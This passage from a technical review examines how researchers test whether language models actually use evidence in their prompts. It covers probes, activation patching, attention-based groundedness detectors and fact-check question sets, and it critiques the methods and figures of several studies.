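$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} = 2.601 - 0.225 \approx 2.38.$$

That is 3.43 bits. The paper gives 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Starting from 50%, the same goal would take only 0.37 nats, so a bias against the right answer greatly increases the number of nats needed to reach it.

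The placeholder can itself affect the answer, so Karim and colleagues suggest repeating the test, once with the evidence deleted and once with it replaced by a mask of the same length, and relying only on conclusions that hold for every version.

### Reading the right value from a wrong run

The main evidence that the model had the value comes from a linear probe. Karim and colleagues ran 800 prompts, trained the probe on half of them to predict the correct value from the residual stream at the final position, and tested it on the other half. The table shows the probe's accuracy on prompts where Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong candidate.

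| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all prompts | Probe at a middle layer | Probe at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value on 74% of the errors, 37 times the rate of guessing. The Fano formula converts 74% to 2.32 nats, about five times the 0.45 nats for the model's own choices. Dividing 0.45 by 2.32 does not give the routing efficiency, because 0.45 is for all prompts, not just the errors. Karim and colleagues also treat the 2.32 figure as a rough guide.

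The result is good evidence that the value reached the last layer, but a trained probe can decode information that the model cannot use. The model turns its final state into logits with a fixed matrix, while the probe learns its own weights from labeled examples. The probe can also exploit regularities in the task. If the question always concerns the first key, as in the sample prompt, the probe can learn to report whichever value came first, and it would score well even if the model had never linked "apple" to KEY1. Asking about KEY2 in half the prompts would test this, because the probe would have to recover the value for the key in the question.

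The drop to 39% and 12% at 512 tokens suggests that the information fades as well as going unused. A better probe might recover more, since this one had only about eight training examples for each value, but it had equally few at 256 tokens. For most errors at the longer distance, there is no direct evidence that the value reached the final state. These are still attention failures, because the value was in the prompt and didn't affect the answer, but the information may have been lost earlier, when attention layers should have carried it forward.

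Karim and colleagues model the fading mathematically as a chain of states in which a fixed share of the information is lost at each filler token. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, because an attention layer at the final position can read directly from the line containing "apple", however much filler comes between. The model shows how fading could happen, and the probe results show that it probably does, but neither establishes that this is the mechanism.

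Their accuracy figures also seem inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-3B on the two-key task with 256 tokens, the table of error types gives an accuracy of 10.7% and the table of probe results gives 20.0%, although the model, filler and number of prompts appear to be identical. With 800 prompts each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Different random choices of words might explain it, and if so, the results depend heavily on the words chosen.

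### Restating the evidence

If the model fails because it does not use distant evidence, repeating the evidence nearer the question should help. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct key-value pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400.

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Before | After restating |
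|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First of three values | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 1,024 | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of three values | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | First of three values | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% |

Karim and colleagues attribute the one failure, in the fifth row, to the model no longer naming any candidate.

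This rules out a complete inability to do the task. It is weaker evidence about what happened to the original line, because the model now has about eight new copies of the answer and could be copying the nearest one. Two controls would help, one in which the inserted lines have the same format but irrelevant content, and one in which they give the competitor's value. If the model answered "banana" just as reliably in the second control, inserting lines would work by overriding the prompt with whatever came last. Karim and colleagues define both controls and supply code for them, but report results for neither.

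Karim and colleagues also tested larger models on a more natural task, in which the model finds a value in a set of notes and picks it from options in random order. Distance explains much less here. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 43.5% of the time with no filler and 43% of the time with 2,048 tokens, and restating raised the latter figure only to 60%. Gemma-2-9b-it improved with distance, from 33% to 82%, because it stopped abstaining. Restating raised its accuracy to at least 99.5% at every distance, including zero. They say they have not shown that the same mechanism operates in ordinary documents, and these results support that caution.

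### Which layers go wrong

To find where the models failed, Karim and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts with the same keys and values. One prompt had random filler, and the other had filler that repeated the competitor and led to an error. They copied the output of one layer at a time from the random-filler run into the run with the error and measured how much each copy closed the gap between the right value and the competitor.

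Of the components Karim and colleagues patched, late attention layers helped most. Patching a single layer closed up to 36% of the gap in Gemma-2-2b-it, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 18% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They patched only the last eight layers, so their results don't show whether earlier layers matter more.

They also conclude that late MLP layers corrupt the answer, but their results don't support this. Copying the last MLP layer's output from the good run widened the gap by about 20% in Qwen and Gemma. If that output had caused the error, replacing it with one from a successful run should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the layer weakens whichever value is ahead, which would be the right value in the good run and the competitor in the bad one.

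### Auditing reasoning steps

Karim and colleagues also study claims that a model bases on its own earlier steps. In one example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters with a running total. When the list gets long, the model gives a final answer of 6 or 8, even though the list is correct.

One audit extends evidence removal to a model's written reasoning. The model writes its reasoning as separate claims and cites the passages that support each one. A second model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the prompt, once with the cited passages in place ($p_1$) and once with their contents blanked ($p_0$). The divergence formula then compares the information the passages supplied with the amount needed to reach a target probability, usually 0.75. The audit flags a claim if its passages supplied less than that amount.

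On the lookup tasks with 2,048 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B-Instruct's reasoning passed the check 69% of the time. Its answers were right 99.5% of the time when the reasoning passed and 63.7% of the time when it was flagged. With 1,024 tokens of filler, flagged answers were right 97% of the time, so nearly all the flags were false alarms.

QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, is closer to ordinary use. The audit passed 21% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers and flagged the rest. The passed answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for the flagged answers. This difference in accuracy stayed between about 20 and 26 points across targets from 0.65 to 0.80 and three versions of the prompt. The audit flagged about 90% of the wrong answers, but flagging the same number of answers at random would have caught about 79% of them.

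The removal step also contributes less than it seems to. The divergence from $p_0$ grows steadily as a probability rises above $p_0$, so if a claim is below the target without the evidence and more probable with it, the test only checks whether $p_1$ is at least 0.75. Removing the evidence changes the result mainly when the verifier would accept the claim without the passages, which is useful to know but less common.

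This probably explains an odd result in a further check on a lookup task, where the pass rate was 66% with 512 tokens of filler, 0% with 1,024 and 100% with 2,048. The average $p_1$ was 0.756, 0.728 and 0.841, respectively. If the values within each condition were close together, a small dip below 0.75 would fail every answer.

Even a perfect audit would show only that the cited passages support the claim. The model could have reached the claim another way and found the citation afterwards, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge.

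### Testing a model from its answers alone

Probes and patching need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for their best models. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, offers a version of the used/available comparison that needs only answers. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full document, with passages chosen by a search system, and with only the passages that human annotators marked as necessary. If $S$ is the average score in each condition, the share of the benefit that the model recovers from the full document is

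$$\frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{isolated}} - S_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose two models each score 0.60 with the full document and 0.90 with the isolated passages. Without evidence, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. With the full document, the first gains 0.50 of a possible 0.80, or 63%, while the second gains 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%. This difference isn't visible in their full-document scores because the second model could get most of its score without the evidence.

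The ratio is meaningless if the isolated passages don't improve the score, and it can exceed 1 if the annotators left out something useful. It also describes a group of questions, so it can't be used to identify the cause of a single error.

Xia tested five open models, one with 8 billion parameters and the others with 12 to 24 billion. On synthetic tasks, the models recovered less of the evidence when it was buried in a long input than when it was presented compactly. But on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, they answered better with the full document than with the passages a search system selected. Omitting a necessary passage may have hurt these answers more than surrounding it with irrelevant ones, although better search narrowed some of the gaps.

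### Long prompts and newer models

Karim and colleagues build on earlier work on long prompts. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either 100 pairs of random keys and values or 30 documents. Only one pair or document contained the answer, and they trained a probe for each layer to predict its position. With the pairs, the best layer's probe was almost always correct even when the model's answer was wrong, a pattern Lu and colleagues call "know but don't tell".

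The probe in that study read only the answer's position, such as document 17. A model could encode that position without encoding the answer, so Karim and colleagues' probe, which recovers the value itself, is a stricter test. Lu and colleagues also found that evidence in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate, and that the later the probe reached its peak, the less often the model answered correctly.

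Researchers have known since 2023 that models use the middle of a long prompt less reliably than the ends, but this doesn't mean the middle goes unused. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against shortening a prompt by cutting its middle, because that can delete the answer.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a problem's position in the prompt still matters in newer models. The researchers placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long stretch of filler. They also tried two copies, either both in the middle or one in the middle and one at the end. The table shows accuracy for five of their nine models with about 8,000 tokens. The filler was other maths problems, which included solutions for Qwen but not for the other models.

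| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

The extra copy in the middle repeats the text without moving it next to the answer, which partly makes up for the controls missing from Karim and colleagues' restating experiment. Repetition alone was nearly enough for Kimi k2.5, but Qwen improved only with a copy at the end. At about 64,000 tokens, even that copy did not fully restore Qwen's performance, which reached 84% compared with 94% when the problem appeared only at the end.

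When the problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. With unrelated prose as filler, most of the older models lost almost no accuracy. The presence of similar text therefore seems to matter more than distance, as it did in Karim and colleagues' prompts. But when the filler consists of unanswered questions, the model also has to work out which one to answer, and Zhang and colleagues accept that confusion about this may explain some of the failures. Each figure is based on only 50 problems.

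Newer models did better, though unevenly. With solved problems as filler at 64,000 tokens, three of the four 2026 releases stayed within 6 points of their accuracy at the end. With unanswered problems as filler, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on model and length. Training can reduce the effect. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on questions built around linked pieces of evidence, found the right document almost perfectly at each of five positions among 20 documents. When trained on other data, the same models fell as low as 71% and 40%.

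The best models are now far better at pure retrieval than the ones Karim and colleagues tested. The MRCR v2 benchmark resembles their question about the first value of a key. The user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. In late 2025, OpenAI claimed near-perfect accuracy for GPT-5.2 Thinking with four such requests and up to 256,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that with eight requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

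The developer reported these figures, and each is the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Given these scores, GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to fail a lookup across a thousand tokens of filler. But the benchmark prompt specifies exactly which passage to find, whereas a model summarising a contract may have to find a clause on page thirty that contradicts what it is about to write, without being directed to it.

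## What attention weights and causal tracing show about a claim's source

In the apple-and-banana task, the prompt was the only possible source, because no training text gives the value of KEY1. Most real questions have two possible sources. If a supplied document says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model writes "Paris", it may have used the document or its parametric knowledge. Deleting the document doesn't show which one it used, because a model that had copied the name could recall it instead. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the source in the model's internal activity.

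### Attention to the prompt

An attention layer contains several *heads*, each with its own attention weights. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the weight each head puts on the prompt with the weight it puts on the text the model has already written. If the prompt has $N$ tokens, the model has written $t-1$ tokens and $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$,

$$A_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_i, \qquad \text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

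*LEMON* (2026), which monitors new models through their attention maps, still uses the method. It adds the convention that $A_{\text{new}}$ is zero for the first token, which has no earlier text to attend to.

These are averages per token. If a 900-token prompt gets 90% of the weight and 100 new tokens get the other 10%, every token gets 0.001 on average and the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on the length of the answer so far. A head that always gave half its weight to a 1,000-token prompt and half to the new tokens would have a ratio of about 0.01 after ten new tokens and 0.09 after a hundred. A detector could therefore learn a claim's position in the answer as well as the model's attention to the prompt.

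Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of text gives 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict from these ratios whether the text was grounded. GPT-4o labeled 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions that came with documents. In a sample of 70 summaries, people agreed with 97% of its labels. The table shows AUROC for classifiers trained on the answers. "Marked spans" means GPT-4o's labels also set where each stretch of text began and ended.

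| Classifier input | Questions, marked spans | Summaries, marked spans | Questions, 8-token windows | Summaries, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Activations from layer 28 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |

The ratios carried over to a new task better than the activations did. But nobody marks the spans in advance when a model is in use, so 0.661 is the more realistic figure for an unfamiliar task.

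The classifier gave some heads negative coefficients, so more attention to the prompt from those heads counted as evidence of an ungrounded claim. A classifier restricted to the 100 most negative heads did about as well (0.744) as one restricted to the 100 most positive (0.754) when both were trained on questions and tested on summaries. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written. The negative coefficients could also be a side effect of fitting a thousand overlapping inputs, since a regression often uses one input to correct for another.

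### The same signal in two models

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used attention to audit clinical summaries without training a classifier. For each token of the summary, they averaged the weights over all heads and layers to get $\bar{a}(i)$, then found the source sentence $S$ with the largest total:

$$c = \max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} \bar{a}(i).$$

The winning sentence serves as the citation, and the values of $c$ across a summary sentence give that summary sentence's groundedness score. Yan and colleagues tested two models on 3,265 doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the source fully supported each statement and identified which source sentences supported it.

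| Measure | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average $c$ over the sentence | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| AUROC, highest $c$ in the sentence | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| AUROC, similarity in meaning to the closest source text | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Citation accuracy (F1), radiology | 97.2% | 92.2% |

The average that worked best for HuatuoGPT, a medically trained model, performed close to chance for Qwen. The paper's main figure for Qwen, 0.586, comes from the best of six ways of combining the token values, and it is still well below the result of a plain comparison of the texts.

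Qwen's citations were accurate. The attention weights identified the right sentences but showed little about whether the summary reported them correctly. For example, a model can put all its attention weight on "no sign of pneumonia" and still write that the patient has pneumonia.

The score was useful for filtering HuatuoGPT's statements. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% raised the share of supported statements from 61.7% to 72.6%, which implies that about four in five of the withheld statements lacked full support.

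Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but the models also come from different generations of the Qwen family. Comparing HuatuoGPT with the model it was built from would be a fairer test. They also report that Qwen's statements were supported 58% of the time when the citation was correct and 42% when it was not, but give an overall rate of 62.2%, which is inconsistent because the overall rate should fall between those two figures.

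### Shortcuts in graphs and tables

A model could also attend to too little of the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 5,000 questions about films. Each came with 20 database entries written as lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The *core* lines are those on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer. Their measure of shortcut reliance is the share of attention on the core lines minus the share on the rest, averaged over layers, heads and answer tokens. The two shares add up to 1, so the median score of 0.727 means about 86% of the attention went to the core lines.

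Li and colleagues predicted that such concentration would lead to errors. Wrong answers did have higher scores on average, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. With 5,000 questions, even a relationship this weak is statistically significant. The prediction is also odd for questions that need only one database entry, because the "shortcut" is then the line that contains the answer.

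Their second measure compares the model's internal state at each answer token with its encoding of the most similar supplied fact. It did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.15 with correctness. Among answers with low similarity, 22.2% were wrong when attention was spread widely and 10.9% when it was concentrated on the core lines, the opposite of what a shortcut account predicts. Answers with high similarity and wide attention had the lowest error rate, 5.0%. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to tables and to questions that need several entries, and acknowledge that the role of attention varies more across tasks than the role of similarity.

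### Whether attention explains an answer

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that would leave the predictions of trained text classifiers, mostly small recurrent networks, almost unchanged. They often found some. They argued that if a classifier makes the same prediction when it attends to other words, its original attention weights don't explain that prediction.

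Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the network fixed, which doesn't show that a network could learn to use such weights in general. They also argued that a set of weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

Li and colleagues cite both papers and take a middle position, that attention weights show how a model routes information but don't faithfully explain its decisions. That fits Qwen's clinical summaries, where attention was a good guide to which passage the model drew on but not to what it claimed.

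If ungrounded claims tend to come with low attention to the prompt, the low attention may be causing them. But the prompt may instead have contained nothing on the point, so the model attended to it less and made something up. Or low attention and ungrounded claims may both become more common towards the end of a long answer. A detector would work equally well in all three cases, so a high AUROC doesn't show which explanation is right. The correlation is still enough to decide which sentences of a summary a doctor should check first.

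Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations, eight tokens at a time. This raised the share of correct summaries on a second news collection from 49.0% to 58.6%. But the method only picks among texts the model has produced and doesn't alter the model's attention, so the gain doesn't show that attending to the prompt makes a claim grounded.

To test whether attention caused a claim, an experimenter has to change the attention, or the information it carries, and see whether the claim changes. Karim and colleagues did this by copying layer outputs between runs. A change in the claim shows that the component can affect the answer, but the original error may still have come from somewhere else.

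### Separate scores for the text and for memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure whether a model keeps what its heads find, as well as where they look. For each head, they took the 10% of document tokens with the most attention and averaged their last-layer states into a vector $e$. They compared this with the last-layer state $x$ at the position where the model is writing:

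$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A low value could mean that the attention head attended to the wrong tokens or that the information was lost later.

For stored knowledge, they turned to the MLP layers, which earlier research had linked to factual memory. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state and so gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. If $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are these probabilities on either side of an MLP layer, the second score is

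$$P = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{after}}),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero if the layer changes nothing. If the probabilities favour Rome before the layer and Paris after it, $P$ is large. The detector adds up $P$ over selected layers and subtracts $E$ over selected heads, with a weight for each score.

Sun and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a dataset where people marked the ungrounded parts of responses to supplied text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average $E$ in grounded responses than in ungrounded ones, and the later MLP layers had a higher $P$ in ungrounded responses.

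Neither score measures exactly what it is meant to. $E$ is high for any word that resembles the attended text, even if the word came from the model's stored knowledge. $P$ counts every change an MLP layer makes, including changes that process information from the document. If a document gives George Harrison's year of birth and the MLP layers help turn it into an age, $P$ rises even though the claim is based on the document.

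For each ungrounded span, Sun and colleagues found the document passage with the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it was relevant to the conflict between the response and the document. GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage and loses the information afterwards. However, they give no matching figure for randomly chosen passages, and GPT-4o might have answered yes for many passages in a short document.

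They also substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text and, in a separate experiment, multiplied the output of five late MLP layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of grounded responses more than the same treatment of neighbouring heads or layers did, so these components matter for producing grounded text. But the responses were grounded to begin with, and a tenfold boost may push a layer far outside its normal range, so neither experiment shows what caused the ungrounded responses.

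Sun and colleagues also tested the opposite change, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the MLP layers whenever the detector's score rose above a threshold during writing. GPT-4o rated the resulting text somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's. This is better evidence that the balance between these heads and layers contributes to ungrounded claims, although it doesn't show which adjustment helped.

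### Tracing an answer when text and memory conflict

When a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the answer shows which of the two the model used. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, used such conflicts in a dataset called Fakepedia. They started with facts that GPT2-XL, a small early model, could recall, made 21,308 false versions of them, and used a language model to write paragraphs implying the false versions. One paragraph places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that then answers "Rome" has used the paragraph, while the answer "Paris" is true but ungrounded.

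Models differed widely when choosing between the two answers. When the models were told to rely only on the paragraph, Mistral-7B chose the grounded answer 92% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 28% of the time. Without that instruction, the figures were 90% and 1%. GPT-4 Turbo's 1% isn't necessarily a fault, since many users would want a model to reject a paragraph that gives the wrong location for the Eiffel Tower.

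To find out where the answers came from, Monea and colleagues adapted *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They first run the model normally and record its activations and the probability $p$ of its answer. They then replace the words that name the subject ("Eiffel Tower") with meaningless tokens, which usually lowers the probability to some value $p_*$. Finally, they repeat the masked run but put back the recorded activations of one component, which gives a probability $p_r$. The component's effect is the share of the lost probability that it restores:

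$$\frac{p_r - p_*}{p - p_*}.$$

If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring the MLP outputs at one token raises it to 0.40, those outputs account for 60% of the drop (0.30 of 0.50).

In both GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, the MLP layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect on ungrounded answers. Earlier studies found that the same position was important for factual recall, so these answers appear to be retrieved from memory. No single component stood out for grounded answers. Part of this contrast may come from the design, because masking the subject directly disrupts recall of a fact about the Eiffel Tower, while a model can copy "Rome" from the paragraph with less reliance on the subject's name. Monea and colleagues restored all the layers at a token together, so the results show which token and type of component mattered, but not which layer.

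A classifier trained on 18 of these effects, using 4,000 GPT2-XL answers, half of them grounded, was right on 92.8% of held-out answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Each effect comes from an intervention, but the link from the pattern of effects to grounding is again a correlation, which might not hold for other kinds of text. In Fakepedia, the answer itself reveals its source. The classifier would be most useful when the document and memory agree, as with an ordinary text that puts the tower in Paris, but then the answer can't be used to check whether the classifier is right.

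### Swapping the document

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) changes the document instead of the model's activations. It replaces the supplied text with random text, keeps the question and the answer so far, and compares the next-token probabilities under the two texts. This works even when the document matches what the model learned in training.

Each token in the vocabulary has a vector that represents it. Let $\mu_{\text{real}}$ be the average of these vectors, scaled to length 1 and weighted by their probabilities with the real document, and let $\mu_{\text{random}}$ be the same average with the random one. The paper defines its score through a general distance between distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy, but with the authors' choice of similarity measure it simplifies to

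$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{random}} \rVert^2.$$

If all the probability moves from one token to another, $E$ is 1 minus their cosine similarity. A move between two unrelated words scores 1, but a move between two city names with a similarity of 0.6 scores only 0.4. $E$ can therefore understate the changes that matter most for facts, such as replacing one city, drug or date with another.

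The measure of stored knowledge uses the logit lens again. Let $p_l$ be the probability that layer $l$ gives to the model's eventual top choice, $p_L$ its final probability, and $H_l$ the entropy (uncertainty) of the layer's prediction. Then

$$I = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\bigl(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\, 1\}\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}.$$

The numerator is large when the top choice appears only in late layers. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is adding information from memory. Their detector averages $0.5\,I - 0.5\,E$ over the tokens of a response.

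They criticise Sun and colleagues for never showing that their scores measure use of the text or of memory, and test four predictions about their own scores. For example, $E$ should be higher when the model writes with a document than without one, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. All four predictions held in all four models with high statistical significance, though this is easy to reach with more than 65,000 tokens. Assuming equal group sizes, the document raised $E$ by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a clear effect, but the gap between summaries and answers was only about 0.05 standard deviations in two of the models. A top choice that emerges only in late layers could also reflect difficult processing of the document, since combining two of its sentences takes several layers too.

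The next table compares AUROC on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions that come with documents. The last column is for length-normalised entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is and does not identify a source.

| Dataset and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 |
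| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

LUMINA usually scores higher, but in two rows it beats plain uncertainty by less than 0.01. In those cases, measuring where a claim came from added almost nothing beyond measuring the model's uncertainty.

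The detector also works when a different model does the scoring. Llama-2-7B detected ungrounded claims in Llama-3-8B's responses at least about as well as Llama-3-8B did, and Yeh and colleagues applied the method to text from GPT-4, whose activations they could not see. Using a different model makes the detector more practical but changes what the score means. When Llama-2-7B scores a GPT-4 response, the score measures how much more or less likely the document makes that response for Llama-2-7B, not what GPT-4 drew on to write it.

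When the model that wrote a claim also scores it, replacing the source document with random text shows whether the document affected the prediction. Attention weights can't show this. But a claim can depend on a document that doesn't support it. If a report says that profits fell by 8% and the model writes that they rose by 8%, replacing the report with random text would make "8" far less likely. The number would look grounded because the model took it from the report, even though the model got the direction of the change wrong.

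## Testing whether the reasoning went wrong

To explain an error like the one about profits, an investigator has to check both whether the model had the facts and how it used them.

In the standard test, the investigator confirms that the model can produce each fact when asked for it alone, then asks a question that requires combining or comparing those facts. Suppose a model claims that Marie Curie was older than Max Planck. If it gives the right birth years in separate conversations (1867 for Curie and 1858 for Planck), missing knowledge does not explain the error. The model may have compared the years wrongly, which would be a reasoning failure, or failed to retrieve one of them while answering, which would be a recall failure.

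### Two scientists and one decisive fact

Hu and colleagues ran this test on a large scale with TrapQA, a two-part question set. One part, Scientist QA, asks a model to choose between two scientists with similar careers. To find such pairs, the researchers collected profiles, with details such as occupation, awards and education, of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages. They removed the names, used an embedding model to compare the profiles by meaning, and kept the closest 0.01% of pairs. For each pair, Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

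One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In two fact checks, each in its own conversation, the model is asked whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

Hu and colleagues tested four model families at two reasoning settings each, with web search turned off. In the main condition, the prompt gave only the two names and the question. In a control condition, it also included both profiles. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns refer to the names-only condition.

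| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Questions with both fact checks passed | Errors when both passed | Share of all errors made with both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90 | 0.17 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22 | 0 | 86.26 | 2.62 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23 | 3.38 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 55.10 |
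| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56 | 0 | 79.28 | 6.04 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50 | 0 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15 | 0 | 97.74 | 2.59 | 80.43 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76 | 0 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26 | 0 | 87.04 | 6.25 | 53.00 |

More reasoning cut the error rate by almost three quarters for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference to GPT-5.2. Gemini made 19 more errors at the higher setting, which could be chance. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may partly explain its low error rates.

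Hu and colleagues conclude that many of the errors come from failing to use knowledge, since the models often made them after passing both fact checks. But the last column can be misleading. Gemini passed both checks on 97% of questions, so most of its few errors were bound to come from those questions. A better measure is the error rate on questions where a model passed both checks, which ranges from 2% to 34%.

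The difficulty extends beyond scientists. On 1,500 similar questions, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 7.2% of the time for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings.

### What a passed fact check shows

Each fact check is a yes/no question that the model answers once. A model that guesses when it doesn't know has a one in four chance of passing both checks if it knows neither fact, and a one in two chance if it knows one. Some of the errors classified as "despite knowledge" must therefore come from missing knowledge.

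The failed checks give a rough estimate of how many passes involved lucky guesses. With low thinking, Claude failed exactly one check on 667 questions and both on 25. If all its wrong answers to the checks were unlucky coin flips, it should have guessed right about as often, and around 640 of the 2,233 questions where it passed both checks would include at least one lucky guess. When Claude failed one check, it chose the wrong scientist 40% of the time. At that rate, the questions with lucky guesses would account for about 256 of the 424 errors it made on questions where it passed both checks. The other 168 errors would be spread over 1,591 questions, an error rate of about 11% instead of 19%.

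Unlike fair coin flips, real guesses can favor one answer. When Claude failed exactly one check at this setting, it answered "no" to both questions 73% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 Chat answered "yes" to both 74% of the time. By this estimate, guessing could still explain more than half of these errors, though probably not all. Repeating each check several times and in several wordings would give a firmer answer.

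The models may also have been guessing on the main question. If wrong answers were mostly guesses and right ones were not, a model's answers should vary more on the questions it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions where it had both facts, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.518, so the model was about as consistent when wrong as when right. This could mean that its errors were confident, or that it guessed on most of the questions, including those it got right.

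### Recall failure or reasoning failure

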